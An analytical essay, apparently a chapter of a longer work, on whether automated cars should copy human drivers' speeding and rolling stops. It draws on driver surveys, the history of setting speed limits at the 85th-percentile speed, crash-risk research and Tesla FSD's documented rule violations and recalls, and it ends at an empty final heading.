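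Peer and Gamliel (2013), in *Pace yourself*, found that people estimate time savings better when they see pace, in minutes per unit of distance, because equal steps in pace save equal amounts of time. In *Estimated time of arrival and debiasing the time saving bias*, Eriksson, Patten and colleagues (2015) put a pace meter in the simulator and repeated the three-minute task. Drivers with an ordinary speedometer saved too little time when they started fast and too much when they started slowly. Those with the pace meter came closer to saving three minutes.

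Drivers with the new meter did change their speeds, but not always downwards. When the starting speed was high, they had to go faster than the others to come closer to the target. The task fixed how much time drivers should save, so it cannot show whether people who see how little they gain would decide that speeding isn't worth it. Some probably would, since 27% in Steinbach and colleagues' survey already gave "it doesn't actually save any time" as a reason for keeping to the limit.

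This cause gives the clearest reason to discount a revealed priority, because the driver has made an arithmetic mistake about her own trip and would presumably accept the correction. But the mistake affects only speeding meant to save time, and the size and direction of the correction depend on the road.

### Risk and skill

Drivers also misjudge how speed affects a crash. In *Driving speed changes and subjective estimates of time savings, accident risks and braking*, Svenson (2009) found that drivers overestimate how much speed they can lose by braking when they have been going too fast. Suppose one car brakes from 30 mph and stops just short of a child in the road. A second car that brakes equally hard from the same point, but starts at 40 mph, would hit the child at √(40² − 30²), or about 26 mph, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Most people would guess a much lower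 figure. The real collision would be even worse, because the faster car also travels farther before its driver reacts.

General questions about danger are weaker evidence, because the answers mix a belief about the odds with a view about which odds are worth running, and statistics can correct only the belief. Just 48% of Zhang and Steinbach's respondents rated driving 15 mph over a freeway limit as very or extremely dangerous. By the fourth-power rule from the worked trip, going from 65 to 80 mph more than doubles the risk of death. The other respondents may be underrating that increase, or they may know about it and still consider twice a very small risk acceptable.

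Overconfidence is better documented. In the same survey, 78% of drivers considered themselves safer than other drivers, 1–2% considered themselves less safe, and 61% considered themselves more skilful. If "other drivers" means the median driver, no more than half can be safer, so at least 28% were wrong. But they may have defined safety differently, since a cautious driver and a quick-witted one can each choose a definition that puts them ahead.

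Drivers who thought themselves more skilful were more likely to report freeway speeding and running red lights more than once in the past month, after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education and region. This could be because overconfidence leads to risk-taking, or because people who take risks and get away with them come to think well of their skill.

A false belief about risk is as good a reason to discount conduct as a false belief about time, but it is harder to identify. A trip can be timed, whereas an individual driver's risk per mile cannot be observed, and a few drivers who speed really are unusually good. Even when a driver is right about her own risk, her reason for speeding transfers poorly to a machine. She may speed because she reacts quickly, but a car that copies her speed may have different brakes and sensors and may fail in different ways.

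### Habit and impulse

Much driving is habitual. When Steinbach and colleagues asked why people speed, 19% said "that's just how I normally drive" was often or always true of them, more than the 17% who blamed a limit that was too low. About 45% were more likely to speed on roads they knew well. British traffic counts loosely fit this pattern. On 30 mph roads, 47% of cars exceeded the limit at weekends, compared with 41% on weekdays, when most people have to be at work on time. Hurry alone doesn't explain that difference, though lighter weekend traffic may.

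The evidence would be stronger if drivers changed their behavior when only their attention had changed. Elliott and Armitage (2006) ran a test close to this in *Effects of implementation intentions on the self-reported frequency of drivers' compliance with speed limits*. They asked some drivers to make a specific plan for when and how they would keep to the limit, and a month later those drivers reported complying more often. A plan doesn't change the fine or the value of the time saved by speeding, so it should not have affected drivers whose speed reflected a settled trade-off. However, the drivers reported their own compliance, and people who have promised researchers that they will keep to the limit may say they did even if they didn't.

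Impulse may explain running red lights better than it explains speeding. Of the drivers who told Zhang and Steinbach that they had run a red light in the past month, more than half had done it just once. Of those who had driven 15 mph over a freeway limit, only about one in six had done so just once. Isolated incidents look more like lapses or misjudged ambers than a policy of putting time above signals, while repeated speeding looks more like a policy or a habit. Stress seems to matter less than one might expect, or at least less consistently, since about as many drivers in the larger survey said it made them less likely to speed (23%) as more likely (21%). THINK!'s *Speed. Check it or regret it*, a British government campaign aimed at young men, also lists driving with friends and getting caught up in the moment as influences, though this is a judgement rather than a measured effect.

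A lapse should count for little as evidence of a driver's priorities, since he did not mean to do it. A habit is more ambiguous because it looks the same whether or not the driver ever thought about it. Someone who has rolled through the same empty junction for ten years may have decided early on that this was acceptable, or he may never have considered it.

### Costs that fall on other people

Even a driver with perfect information and complete self-control may go faster than is good for society. Van Benthem found that speeding up could be worthwhile for the driver but not for society. The driver's calculation compares the time saved with fuel use, damage to the car and the driver's own injuries. The calculation for society also includes injuries to other people, pollution and its effects on health.

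Van Benthem found that when western states raised speed limits by 10 mph, traffic sped up by only 3 to 4 mph. He estimated that carbon monoxide near the affected freeways still rose by 14–24%, and that the total costs of the change were two to seven times its total benefits. He regards the gap between what drivers gain and what society gains from faster driving as a strong argument for having speed limits at all. Injuries to other road users would create that gap even without the effects on pollution and health, which are less certain.

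Half of Steinbach and colleagues' respondents said they hold back from speeding because it puts other road users at risk. More said they do so to avoid an accident (72%) or a ticket (79%), and just 6% mentioned the environment. If these answers are honest, drivers give some weight to the safety of people they might hit, but almost none to the effect of their exhaust on the people who breathe it.

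This is a reason to discount the revealed priority even though nobody has made a mistake. The driver's conduct may be a good guide to what she wants for herself, but it is a poor guide to how a car should treat a pedestrian or a family living beside the freeway, because she considered their interests only as far as she chose to. Better information would not solve this, since she could know all of van Benthem's figures and still prefer to arrive earlier. The problem remains even if most residents near the freeway also drive. Each of them gets the whole benefit of his own speed and bears only a small part of its harm, so all of them can do what suits them individually and end up worse off.

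### The police and the surrounding traffic

In Steinbach and colleagues' survey, the average speed at which drivers said "speeding" begins was 1 or 2 mph below the speed at which they expected the police to act, on every type of road, and 7 to 11 mph below the speed they called dangerous. Drivers seem to define speeding more by what the police tolerate than by the legal limit or the danger. People answered the three questions together, so one answer may have influenced the next, but many participants in earlier focus groups similarly treated about 10 mph over the limit as acceptable and unlikely to bring a fine.

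An enforced rule can also produce obedience that reveals nothing about anyone's priorities. In Britain, 36% of articulated lorries exceeded their speed limit on single carriageways in 2024, compared with 2% on motorways. By law these lorries carry a device that holds them to 56 mph, which makes speeding almost impossible on motorways, where their limit is 60 mph, but not on single carriageways, where it is 50 mph or less. An engineer who inferred drivers' priorities from motorway trips alone would conclude that they care a great deal about speed limits.

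An engineer who wants to know how drivers themselves rank obeying the law against saving time should correct for enforcement in both directions. Fear of a fine makes drivers look more law-abiding than they are, and when police reliably tolerate slight speeding, it looks like a considered choice. The correction doesn't show how strictly a machine should obey the law, because the tolerance reflects a decision about when to issue tickets.

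Surrounding traffic also influences how fast people drive. In the AAA survey of speeding, 49% agreed that it was safer for them to drive with the flow than to obey the limit, and 20% disagreed. About a fifth said they often or always speed to avoid holding others up. The motives are hard to separate, because 58% also said they match the speed of traffic to avoid enforcement. Zhang and Steinbach found that drivers who saw more risky driving in their neighbourhood were more likely to report speeding on freeways. This could be because drivers imitate each other, or because people who speed tend to believe that everybody does.

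Suppose a driver would most like everyone to do 70 mph, would accept everyone doing 80, and most dislikes driving at a different speed from everyone else. She will match the traffic around her, whether it is moving at 70 or 80. If enough drivers share her preferences, traffic can settle at either speed, and recordings from a road that has settled at 80 will never show that its drivers would be happier at 70. Their conduct is good evidence of how people want to drive when others are already speeding, but much weaker evidence of how fast they want traffic to go. The difference matters if many of the cars on the road will run on an ordering copied from that conduct.

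### Whether survey answers are cheap talk

All of this treats people's driving as falling short of what they say they want. An economist might instead treat the driving as the sincere answer and the questionnaire responses as good manners. People risk nothing by telling a researcher that speeding is wrong, and saying so makes them look responsible. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Someone who drives at 80 risks her money, her licence and, to a small extent, her life because she believes the trip is worth it, and she does so again the next day.

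The AAA surveys offer some support for it, because agreement shrinks as the questions get closer to measures that could penalise respondents. While 90% of Zhang and Steinbach's respondents expected disapproval of driving 10 mph over the limit on residential streets, only 47% supported cameras that would ticket drivers for exceeding that margin there. Steinbach and colleagues worded the camera question differently and found 59% support for cameras in the respondent's own neighbourhood, still a large drop. In their survey, 87% took some step to avoid enforcement, although that includes innocent measures such as using cruise control. But 42% warned other drivers about enforcement, for example by flashing their headlights. Warning others takes a little effort and brings no direct benefit to the person doing it, so it is hard to reconcile with a settled wish that others would slow down.

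People's accounts of their own conduct are also unreliable. In the same survey, 73% said they were less likely to speed in the dark. On British 30 mph roads, the counters recorded 42% of cars over the limit during the day and 56% between six in the evening and six in the morning. The survey and the counts come from different countries, some of those evening hours are light in summer, and people who drive at night may not be typical. Still, emptier roads seem to affect speeding more than drivers realise.

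The objection is strongest against broad questions about approval. A driver who says that running a red light is unacceptable probably pictures somebody racing through a busy crossing, not herself driving through a late amber on an empty road. The question left out the context of her actual choice, and there is no evidence that she would have given the same answer with that context included.

The argument from stakes is weaker as a reason to trust conduct in general. Having something at stake makes people sincere, but a sincere driver can still overestimate the minutes she saves by speeding. Repetition does little to correct her, because she never drives the same trip at both speeds at once. She also learns little about risk from thousands of trips without a crash, since she would have the same record whether her risk was average or double. The argument also does not cover harm to other people,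 because they are the ones who bear it.

Resistance to cameras has other explanations too. In Steinbach and colleagues' survey, 46% thought that governments install them mainly to raise money. People who distrust the government's motives can oppose cameras even if they want slower streets.

A fairer test would ask people whether they would accept limits on their own driving. In the survey, nearly a quarter of drivers wanted their next car to have a speed limiter they could not override, and more than half would accept the mildest form of the device, a warning. These are only questionnaire answers, and nobody had to buy anything, but wanting a limiter for oneself is more specific and less flattering than disapproving of speeders. If drivers want the limiter and speed anyway, their trips are poor evidence of how they would like a car to behave. The remaining three quarters include people who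 are content with the way they drive and people who distrust the device, and telling them apart would require different questions.

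## The case for following human practice

Copying human drivers may be justified even though they misjudge time and risk and give too little weight to harm to other people. If everyone else is driving at 110 km/h for bad reasons, driving at 100 among them may be dangerous. Defenders of copying also argue that drivers know things the law leaves out, and that people are entitled to make their own choices.

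### What other road users expect

Drivers get through traffic largely by predicting one another. When a gap opens, the second driver in the queue expects the car ahead to take it and begins to roll. If that car is automated and keeps waiting, he may run into it. Automated vehicles were involved in just under 20 crashes in 2015, mostly conventional cars hitting the back of slow-moving automated ones, with little damage. Two human drivers can clear up a misunderstanding with a wave or a glance, which an automated car can't do. A consultant to a Dutch government programme suggested giving cars "naughty software", which would break a rule in situations where many people break it.

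These crashes are weak evidence for letting automated cars break rules. Without a comparable figure for human drivers, they don't show that automated cars crashed unusually often. A car can also be slow to take a gap when no law requires it to wait, and developers could fix that without letting the car break the law. Other drivers' expectations also matter only when other drivers are present. A driver close behind may expect the car ahead to roll past a stop sign, but that is no reason to do so at an empty junction.

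Some philosophers reply that the drivers could adapt instead. Governments could require speed limiters in new conventional cars and in most old ones, which can be fitted with them at reasonable cost. Alcohol locks and collision warnings would also make people drive more like a careful machine. Some drivers would object that this takes away their freedom, as a Canadian truck driver did in court when he was ordered to use a limiter. The philosophers answer that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, only the physical ability. Choosing to obey the law may be part of human dignity, but drivers with limiters would still have plenty of other traffic rules to obey by choice. The philosophers add that people who keep driving themselves once a much safer way of travelling exists have a duty to take extra precautions.

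This reply shows that a mismatch between cars and drivers is not in itself a reason to change the cars. It is less useful to a developer whose cars have to share the road with drivers who have not adapted. It also assumes that speeding creates more risk than the public has democratically agreed to accept, which is doubtful where engineers based the limit on how fast people were already driving. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), every strategy proposed so far for coordinating people and automated vehicles compromises some human value, such as safety, democracy or accountability.

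### Does variance matter more than speed?

A car that keeps to 100 km/h in faster traffic may also cause conflicts even if everyone knows what it will do. If it meets k(u) vehicles per kilometre travelling at each speed u, then a car at speed v passes, or has pass it,

Σ k(u) · |v − u|

vehicles an hour. With ten cars per kilometre all doing 110, a car doing 100 has 100 others overtake it every hour, while a car doing 110 has none. When speeds vary, the total is lowest at the median, where going slightly faster adds as many passes as it avoids. Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher, worked out this relationship in 1971 and concluded that campaigns against speeding should also warn about slow driving.

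Crash data seemed to support following human practice. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) describes the best-known study, in which David Solomon compared the speeds of about 10,000 crash-involved drivers with those of normal traffic on 600 miles of rural highway. Crash rates followed a U-shaped curve, lowest near the average speed and rising on both sides of it. A 1968 study found the same curve on interstates. In 1985 the economist Charles Lave argued that speed limits should aim to reduce variance in speed, even if that sometimes meant raising the limits.

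Later research removed much of the left side of the U, which showed a higher crash risk for slow vehicles. Solomon's crash speeds came from police, drivers and witnesses, who are often wrong. Many of the slow vehicles were probably turning or stopping, but he compared them with traffic measured away from junctions, which made slow driving look more dangerous than it was. A team in Indiana studied 114 crashes using trained investigators and sensors in the road surface. Turning vehicles were involved in 44% of them. When those crashes were excluded, risk hardly varied within 15 mph of the average speed, but vehicles travelling much faster or slower than average crashed at about six times the average rate.

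Australian researchers found no extra risk for slow drivers. One group compared more than 150 cars in injury crashes with other traffic in 60 km/h zones. Risk was lowest near or below the median speed and rose steeply above it. Nearly 25% of the crashed cars had been going faster than 72 km/h, compared with 2% of ordinary traffic. The overtaking theory also doesn't easily explain deaths, since only about 5% of fatal American crashes in 1996 involved vehicles travelling in the same direction.

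Researchers still study speed variance, however. A 1990 study of urban roads reproduced the U-shaped curve, although it again relied on police estimates of speed. *Safety performance metrics for decision making* found that, on main roads in Georgia, the differences between percentile speeds were more informative about crashes than any single percentile. One measure it proposes is the gap between the median and the 85th percentile, the speed that 85% of vehicles do not exceed. But that gap is widest where some drivers go much faster than the rest, so it may reflect the danger of the fastest drivers rather than of those who keep to the limit.

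A car driving at 100 km/h in 110 km/h traffic is 10 km/h (about 6 mph) slower than the vehicles around it, well inside the range where the Indiana team found little difference in risk. Speeding up to match the traffic would also make any crash worse. The evidence therefore supports keeping a car from driving far slower than the traffic, particularly on fast roads, but gives little support to copying ordinary speeding.

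### When a rule should bend

Suppose a double-parked truck blocks a lane bounded by a solid line. Most drivers would cross the line when the way was clear, and few people would want them to wait for the truck's owner. The car-technology company Aptiv uses this example to argue that automated cars must sometimes put common practice ahead of the written rules. Bogdoll and colleagues add that planners built on rulebooks need limits on how far they may depart from a rule, and that data on human driving could supply those limits. They suggest that such data may show how important a rule really is, whereas developers' assumptions may be biased.

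This is a good argument for copying exceptions that depend on the situation. If drivers cross solid lines almost only when something blocks the lane, they are probably responding to a reason the rule left out, but if they exceed the limit by 10 km/h on every clear road, that shows only that they are willing to go faster. Bogdoll and colleagues distinguish conformity in a single situation from conformity across a dataset, and their method measures the latter. Their results therefore show how far drivers bend two rules, but not when they were right to do so.

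A developer can also adopt useful exceptions from human driving without copying the rest. Aptiv writes common practices into a hierarchy of rules that keeps avoiding collisions as the priority, and someone at the company has to decide which practices to include.

### Whose choice is it?

A car that refuses to exceed the speed limit replaces its occupant's judgement with its maker's. If she values her time highly and accepts the extra risk, overruling her for her own good is paternalistic. That complaint is fair for choices that affect mainly the people inside, such as how firmly the car brakes or corners. But by speeding she would also accept risk on behalf of pedestrians and other drivers, and protecting them isn't paternalistic.

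Copying a driver's habits doesn't necessarily respect her choice either. The studies by Basu and Tennant and their colleagues suggest that many people want an automated car to be more cautious or law-abiding than human drivers. A manufacturer that made these people's cars drive the way they do would be overruling them too.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, give a more exact account of when interference is wrong. They hold that people violate someone's autonomy when they act inconsistently with that person's ethical plans without informed consent. But plans have conditions. A man who steps into the road to reach a bus stop plans to cross only if no cars are coming, so a bystander who pulls him back from a car he has overlooked does not go against his plan.

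The same reasoning applies to drivers who misjudge how much time speeding saves. A driver who plans to speed only if it saves five minutes has no complaint when the car keeps to the limit on a trip where speeding would save 30 seconds. But if a driver knows speeding would save only 30 seconds and still wants to speed, the car overrides that choice, and its maker has to justify this by the risk to other people.

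### From what people do to what a car should do

Kim and colleagues object to copying on more basic grounds, because a description of how people behave does not by itself imply how anyone ought to behave. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. The remarks were not acceptable just because Tay had learned them accurately.

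A developer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever they are, but that premise would itself need defending. Learning only from good people doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to identify them. Research on unconscious bias also suggests that even conscientious people act against their own principles without noticing, and professional ethicists are biased too.

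Kim and colleagues want ethical principles to supply the "ought" and observation to supply the facts. One of their principles requires that a person's reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner fails this test if other drivers would start to ignore sirens once every ambulance used them all the time. Another principle is to choose the action with the best expected results for everyone affected. In some countries, drivers join a main road without waiting for a gap, and the traffic makes room for them. Elsewhere, other drivers don't expect this, so it could cause a crash. Local practice therefore helps determine the right action because it affects the consequences, but it does not justify the action on its own.

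A defender of copying can accept all this and state the missing premise. It might be that a car should avoid creating risk by surprising people, which, together with the facts about local driving, justifies adopting the merging custom. Or it might be that a practice that has survived millions of trips is likely to work better than a rule an engineer invents, especially if experts are biased too. Neither premise supports copying everything. The first gives no reason to roll through an empty junction. The second is convincing only where drivers would have noticed the practice failing, as they would with a badly timed merge but not with a small increase in the risk of death.

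### Speed limits taken from drivers

American traffic engineers have set speed limits by copying drivers for decades. They measure the speeds of vehicles in free-flowing traffic, find the 85th percentile and post a limit at or near it, usually in steps of 5 mph. Many of the same arguments support having self-driving cars copy human drivers. Engineers assumed that most drivers choose a reasonable speed for the road, that a limit near that speed reduces variation in speed, and that the law should not turn ordinary careful people into offenders. Such a limit also lets the police concentrate on the fastest drivers.

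Taylor and Hwang (2020), in *Eighty-five percent solution*, found that the rule is decades older than Solomon's 1964 study, to which many accounts trace it. Their history also appears in *Research Synthesis for the California Zero Traffic Fatalities Task Force* (Grembek, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In 1937 a committee of the National Safety Council, a non-profit, reasoned that most drivers must usually drive safely, since there was only one injury accident per 250,000 miles. It suggested starting from the speed that 80 or 90% of vehicles did not exceed on roads with few or no past collisions. A 1938 pamphlet settled on 85%, but called it "absolutely necessary" to check the result against accidents and adjust it.

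Engineers were supposed to take the 85th percentile speed as a starting point, then check and correct it, but over the following decades they increasingly left out the check. A 1958 textbook treated the 85th percentile as a good guide to the proper limit and drivers above it as the main safety problem.

### How the limit can chase the traffic

The rule has a further weakness if drivers respond to the limits that engineers derive from their speeds. Suppose a road has a 65 mph limit and an 85th percentile speed of 72. The engineer rounds to the nearest 5 and posts 70. Drivers speed up, so the next survey gives a higher figure, which justifies a higher limit. If speeds rise by 0.6 mph for every 1 mph added to the limit, the process runs as follows:

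| Current limit (mph) | 85th percentile speed (mph) | Next limit (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 72 | 70 |
| 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 75 | 78 | 80 |
| 80 | 81 | 80 |

In this invented example, the limit rises by 15 mph and then stops, although the road hasn't changed. How far it rises depends on how strongly drivers respond to it. If they ignored the sign, the limit would stop at 70 mph. If speeds rose by 3.5 mph for every 10 mph added to the limit, as in the western states van Benthem studied, it would stop at 75 mph. It would keep rising forever only if drivers always stayed a fixed margin, such as 7 mph, above the limit.

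The response of 0.6 comes from Utah, which raised the limit from 75 to 80 mph on parts of its rural interstates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reports that car speeds there rose by an average of 3.1 mph. Speeds also rose by 2.6 mph at three nearby locations where the limit was still 75, perhaps because drivers had got used to going faster. A percentile survey would then have supported a higher limit at those locations too.

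Evidence for the whole loop is weaker. On Montana's rural interstates, speeds rose gradually by 10 to 15 mph over nearly two decades. Hauer pointed out that repeatedly setting limits at the 85th percentile of speeds could produce such an increase, and Grembek and colleagues consider this a very plausible cause. But speeds also rose while the law and the road stayed the same, which a higher limit on that road cannot explain, and speed records are missing for several of the years in between. Texas, whose procedures emphasise the 85th percentile, raised the limit on part of State Highway 130 from 70 to 75 mph in 2011 and to 80 a year later. This is consistent with the loop, but the state may simply have wanted faster roads.

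Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. In one American dataset, average speeds changed by less than 1.5 mph when authorities raised or lowered the posted limits. Higher limits reduced violations, but mainly because they made the same speeds legal. According to a review by the Minnesota research body LRRB, many states also post limits well below the 85th-percentile speed, which interrupts the loop. The drift is therefore a risk where drivers respond strongly to higher limits and engineers apply the rule mechanically, but it probably accounts for only part of the long rise in American speeds.

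In 2017 the NTSB concluded that there was no strong evidence that the 85th percentile is the safest speed on all types of road, and that relying on it can push speeds up. It was particularly concerned about cities, where the drivers whose speeds are measured are not the only people at risk. City officials told the agency that they wanted lower limits to protect pedestrians, but that state policies based on the 85th percentile often made this difficult. The NTSB estimated that 49% of fatal speeding crashes in cities happened on state-run roads. It asked the Federal Highway Administration to drop its advice that limits should be within 5 mph of the 85th percentile, to require engineers to consider crash records and pedestrian activity, and to base urban limits partly on what the human body can survive.

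In December 2023 the agency published a new edition of its national manual on traffic signs and signals. The new edition gives the 85th percentile less weight but keeps it, and lists six factors for engineers to consider, Route Fifty's *Feds tout pedestrian, cyclist safety measures in new road design rules* (2023) reported. Engineers should no longer use the percentile on main roads in cities and suburbs without taking the surroundings into account, according to Salud America!'s *Hit or Miss*. Some states have since changed how they set limits, while others have kept the old method, Fortune (2025) reported. The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), whose early handbooks helped spread the rule, now advises engineers to review the road and its surroundings when traffic is faster than intended, rather than automatically raise the limit.

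### Cars that learn from traffic they have changed

Automated cars could create a similar loop. This is an inference from the history of speed limits, and researchers have not observed it in traffic. Suppose 75% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign, and a car that always takes the best-scoring option learns from them to roll every time. Once such cars make up a fifth of the traffic, 80% of vehicles will roll, even if human drivers behave as before. An engineer who retrains on recordings of all the vehicles will then overestimate how much people care about time relative to stopping.

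Developers can prevent this by removing automated cars from the data, if they can identify them, but the cars' influence on human drivers is harder to remove. If drivers match the traffic around them, as many say they do, some will speed up to match a fleet that does 110 where the limit is 100. Their trips will then look like independent evidence that people prefer that speed.

The feedback loop can also lower speeds. If the first automated cars keep to the speed limit and some drivers follow at that speed, later recordings will show slower traffic, and a car trained on those recordings will drive more slowly too.

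## Automated cars that broke traffic rules as people do

Automated cars on public roads already break some of the rules that human drivers break. Most of the documented cases involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the person at the wheel supervises. Programmers wrote the driving decisions in code for early versions, but later versions learned them from video of people driving, so only the later versions are evidence of what happens when a car learns a rule ordering from demonstrations.

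A violation alone doesn't show how a car orders its priorities. A car that detects a stop sign and rolls past it is putting something else above the rule. If the car drives through because a branch hides the sign, its perception has failed and its ordering may be fine. Some failures fall in between, as when a car reads a sign correctly but applies it to the wrong street. The circumstances can help distinguish these cases. A car that ranks time above stopping would probably roll mainly through empty junctions, while one that misses signs would probably drive through busy ones too.

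### The programmed rolling stop

Tesla's engineers programmed the rolling stop as an option in the beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD). Drivers turned it on by choosing a mode called "Assertive", Insurance Journal reported in 2022. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* lists the other conditions. The junction had to be an all-way stop, and every road into it had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), have sufficient visibility, and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

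The software was clearly acting on a priority. It identified the junction, checked for danger and then put saving a few seconds ahead of obeying the law. It still put safety first, as far as the car could detect danger, and rolled through only where the roads were slow and nobody seemed to be around.

The option appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began asking about it. Tesla met the agency's staff on 10 and 19 January 2022 and agreed to a recall on 20 January. NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) lists up to 53,822 affected cars. Tesla disabled the option with a software update, so owners didn't have to bring their cars in.

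Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that there had been no safety issues. He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the option. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about half a metre to stop from 2 mph, and just under 2 metres from the 5.6 mph ceiling.

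The clean record is weak evidence because most of the cars with the beta software had the option for less than four months. Their number grew from a few thousand at the end of September to nearly 60,000 in January. Musk's other argument assumes that the car detects everyone present. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the car rolls anyway, whereas a full stop would give the system more time to detect her.

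NHTSA pointed out that the federal ban on selling cars with safety defects also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe", so it did not need to show that the software had malfunctioned. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, accordingly describes the feature as a safety defect, even though it worked as intended.

### The 2023 recall

A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the beta software. NHTSA had found in its own tests that the cars sometimes failed to stop fully at stop signs, went straight on from turn-only lanes, or entered junctions on a yellow light without proper caution. Tesla agreed to the recall while "not concurring with the agency's analysis" (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*).

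Incomplete stops had therefore continued after Tesla removed the rolling-stop option. The car may have missed signs, or its code may have failed to bring it to a full stop; the cause isn't clear from the recall notice. Going straight from a turn-only lane looks more like a mistake about the road layout than a preference for speed, since it saves little time.

The notice also described two problems with speed limits. The software could respond poorly when the limit changed, which may simply have been a fault in detecting or applying the new limit. It also didn't adequately account for drivers who adjusted the car's speed to exceed the limit. In that second case, the driver put speed above the law, and Tesla's design let her impose that priority on the car.

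### Learning to roll from video

In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of FSD. Version 12 had almost none of version 11's more than 300,000 lines of code, and had learned to drive from videos recorded by Teslas on the road. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reported that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed down but drove over the painted stop marking without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that Tesla's data showed only 0.5% of people actually stopping at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

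This drive is good evidence that a car can learn a human priority. Nobody had programmed the roll, nearly all the drivers in Tesla's data rolled, and the car slowed as though it had detected the sign. But the evidence comes from only one junction, and the roll could also have been a mistake. On the same trip the car almost ran a red light before Musk intervened, apparently because it misinterpreted something about that junction.

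NBC Connecticut's reporters counted full stops 24% of the time, far more often than Elluswamy's 0.5%. They may have defined a stop differently. A car's sensors can detect that it is still creeping at half a mile an hour when a reporter would say it had stopped, and Tesla may have counted only stops made before the line. The drivers, roads and traffic also differed. Elluswamy's figure is therefore better evidence of what Tesla's training data contained than of how often a police officer would see a violation.

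If the figure is right, a network that only copied drivers would almost never come to a full stop. For full stops and rolls to have equal total weight in training, each full stop would have to count 199 times as much as a roll, or about three times as much at the Connecticut rate. Even then, the network might learn to stop for other cars and still roll through empty junctions, because many of the drivers who stopped were probably waiting for cross-traffic.

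The system later had trouble with stop signs in Europe too. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European approval, includes tests on fixed routes in six cities in 2025. FSD passed 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests, compared with 99.2% of tests at intersections. Among the 24 types of test, only bus lanes had a lower pass rate than stop signs. The car failed a test if the safety driver had to intervene to keep it safe or legal, so the failures could include attempted rolls and missed signs. A roll may have counted as a pass if the driver didn't intervene.

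### Permission to keep up with traffic

In the same filing, Tesla openly requests permission for FSD to exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to drive at an appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic. This priority would be deliberate, because the car could exceed the limit even when it had read the sign correctly. Nearly half the drivers in Steinbach and colleagues' survey would probably sympathise, since they thought it safer to drive with the flow than to obey the limit.

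To support the request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected moments when FSD was driving above the detected speed limit on European roads and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way. Excluding slow traffic left 680. In all but 12 of these, the car was at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it, and in those 12 it was no faster than the fastest of those vehicles.

This suggests that FSD rarely sets the pace when it speeds in traffic. But the selection leaves out empty roads, where there is no traffic to keep up with. It also counts vehicles behind the Tesla, and drivers stuck there have to match its speed, so in some cases the Tesla is partly being compared with itself. The analysis also can't show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla chose only moments when it was already speeding.

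Tesla also argues that FSD is safer overall. It reports major collision rates 40–69% lower with FSD than when people drive Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that drivers may use FSD more in easier conditions. Even if FSD is responsible for the whole difference, the speeding may not contribute to it. A system that never gets tired could be safer than human drivers even though it speeds, and could become safer by keeping to the limit.

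European regulators have disagreed about Tesla's FSD Supervised. The Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026, and Belgium and several other countries followed. Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla let FSD exceed speed limits, and it thought this should not be permitted, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads* (2026).

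### Low-speed streets in Belgium

In July 2026, johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km with FSD over three days. Its study, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), published in September, reports that in the Brussels region the car broke the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested. Its average speed in those cases was 44 km/h. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, it drove too fast in 42% of cases. Citing the World Health Organization, the group says a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

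A rate of 55% may be no worse than human driving. British traffic counters recorded 76% of cars exceeding the limit on 20 mph (about 32 km/h) roads, although that is a share of cars at a few fixed sites, not of road sections. A system that learned from people could well have learned to speed on streets like these.

Another explanation is that the car may have been using the wrong speed limit. Its display was wrong in about 90% of the 30 km/h zones, and often showed 50 even after the car had recognised the sign. If the planner also used 50, a car doing 44 was within the limit it had been given. The fault would then lie in working out where a sign applies, since the camera had read it correctly. Researchers could test the two explanations by looking at the zones where the display was right. If the car sped just as often there, the wrong limit can't be the main cause.

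The group also tested six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reported in November that the car repeatedly tried to overtake and that the supervising driver sometimes had to abort the manoeuvre. Despite that title, johanna.be found FSD generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and it often gave way to them.

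That courtesy makes it unlikely that the car broke the rules because it gave cyclists' safety a low priority. The car did not show the correct limit on any of the six streets, and the group concluded that FSD doesn't recognise the special rules there. Scandinavian regulators had already complained that Tesla's training data came largely from Californian conditions. A considerate Californian driver new to Brussels might make the same mistake, so a car can copy good drivers accurately and still break another country's law.

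### Who chose the speed?

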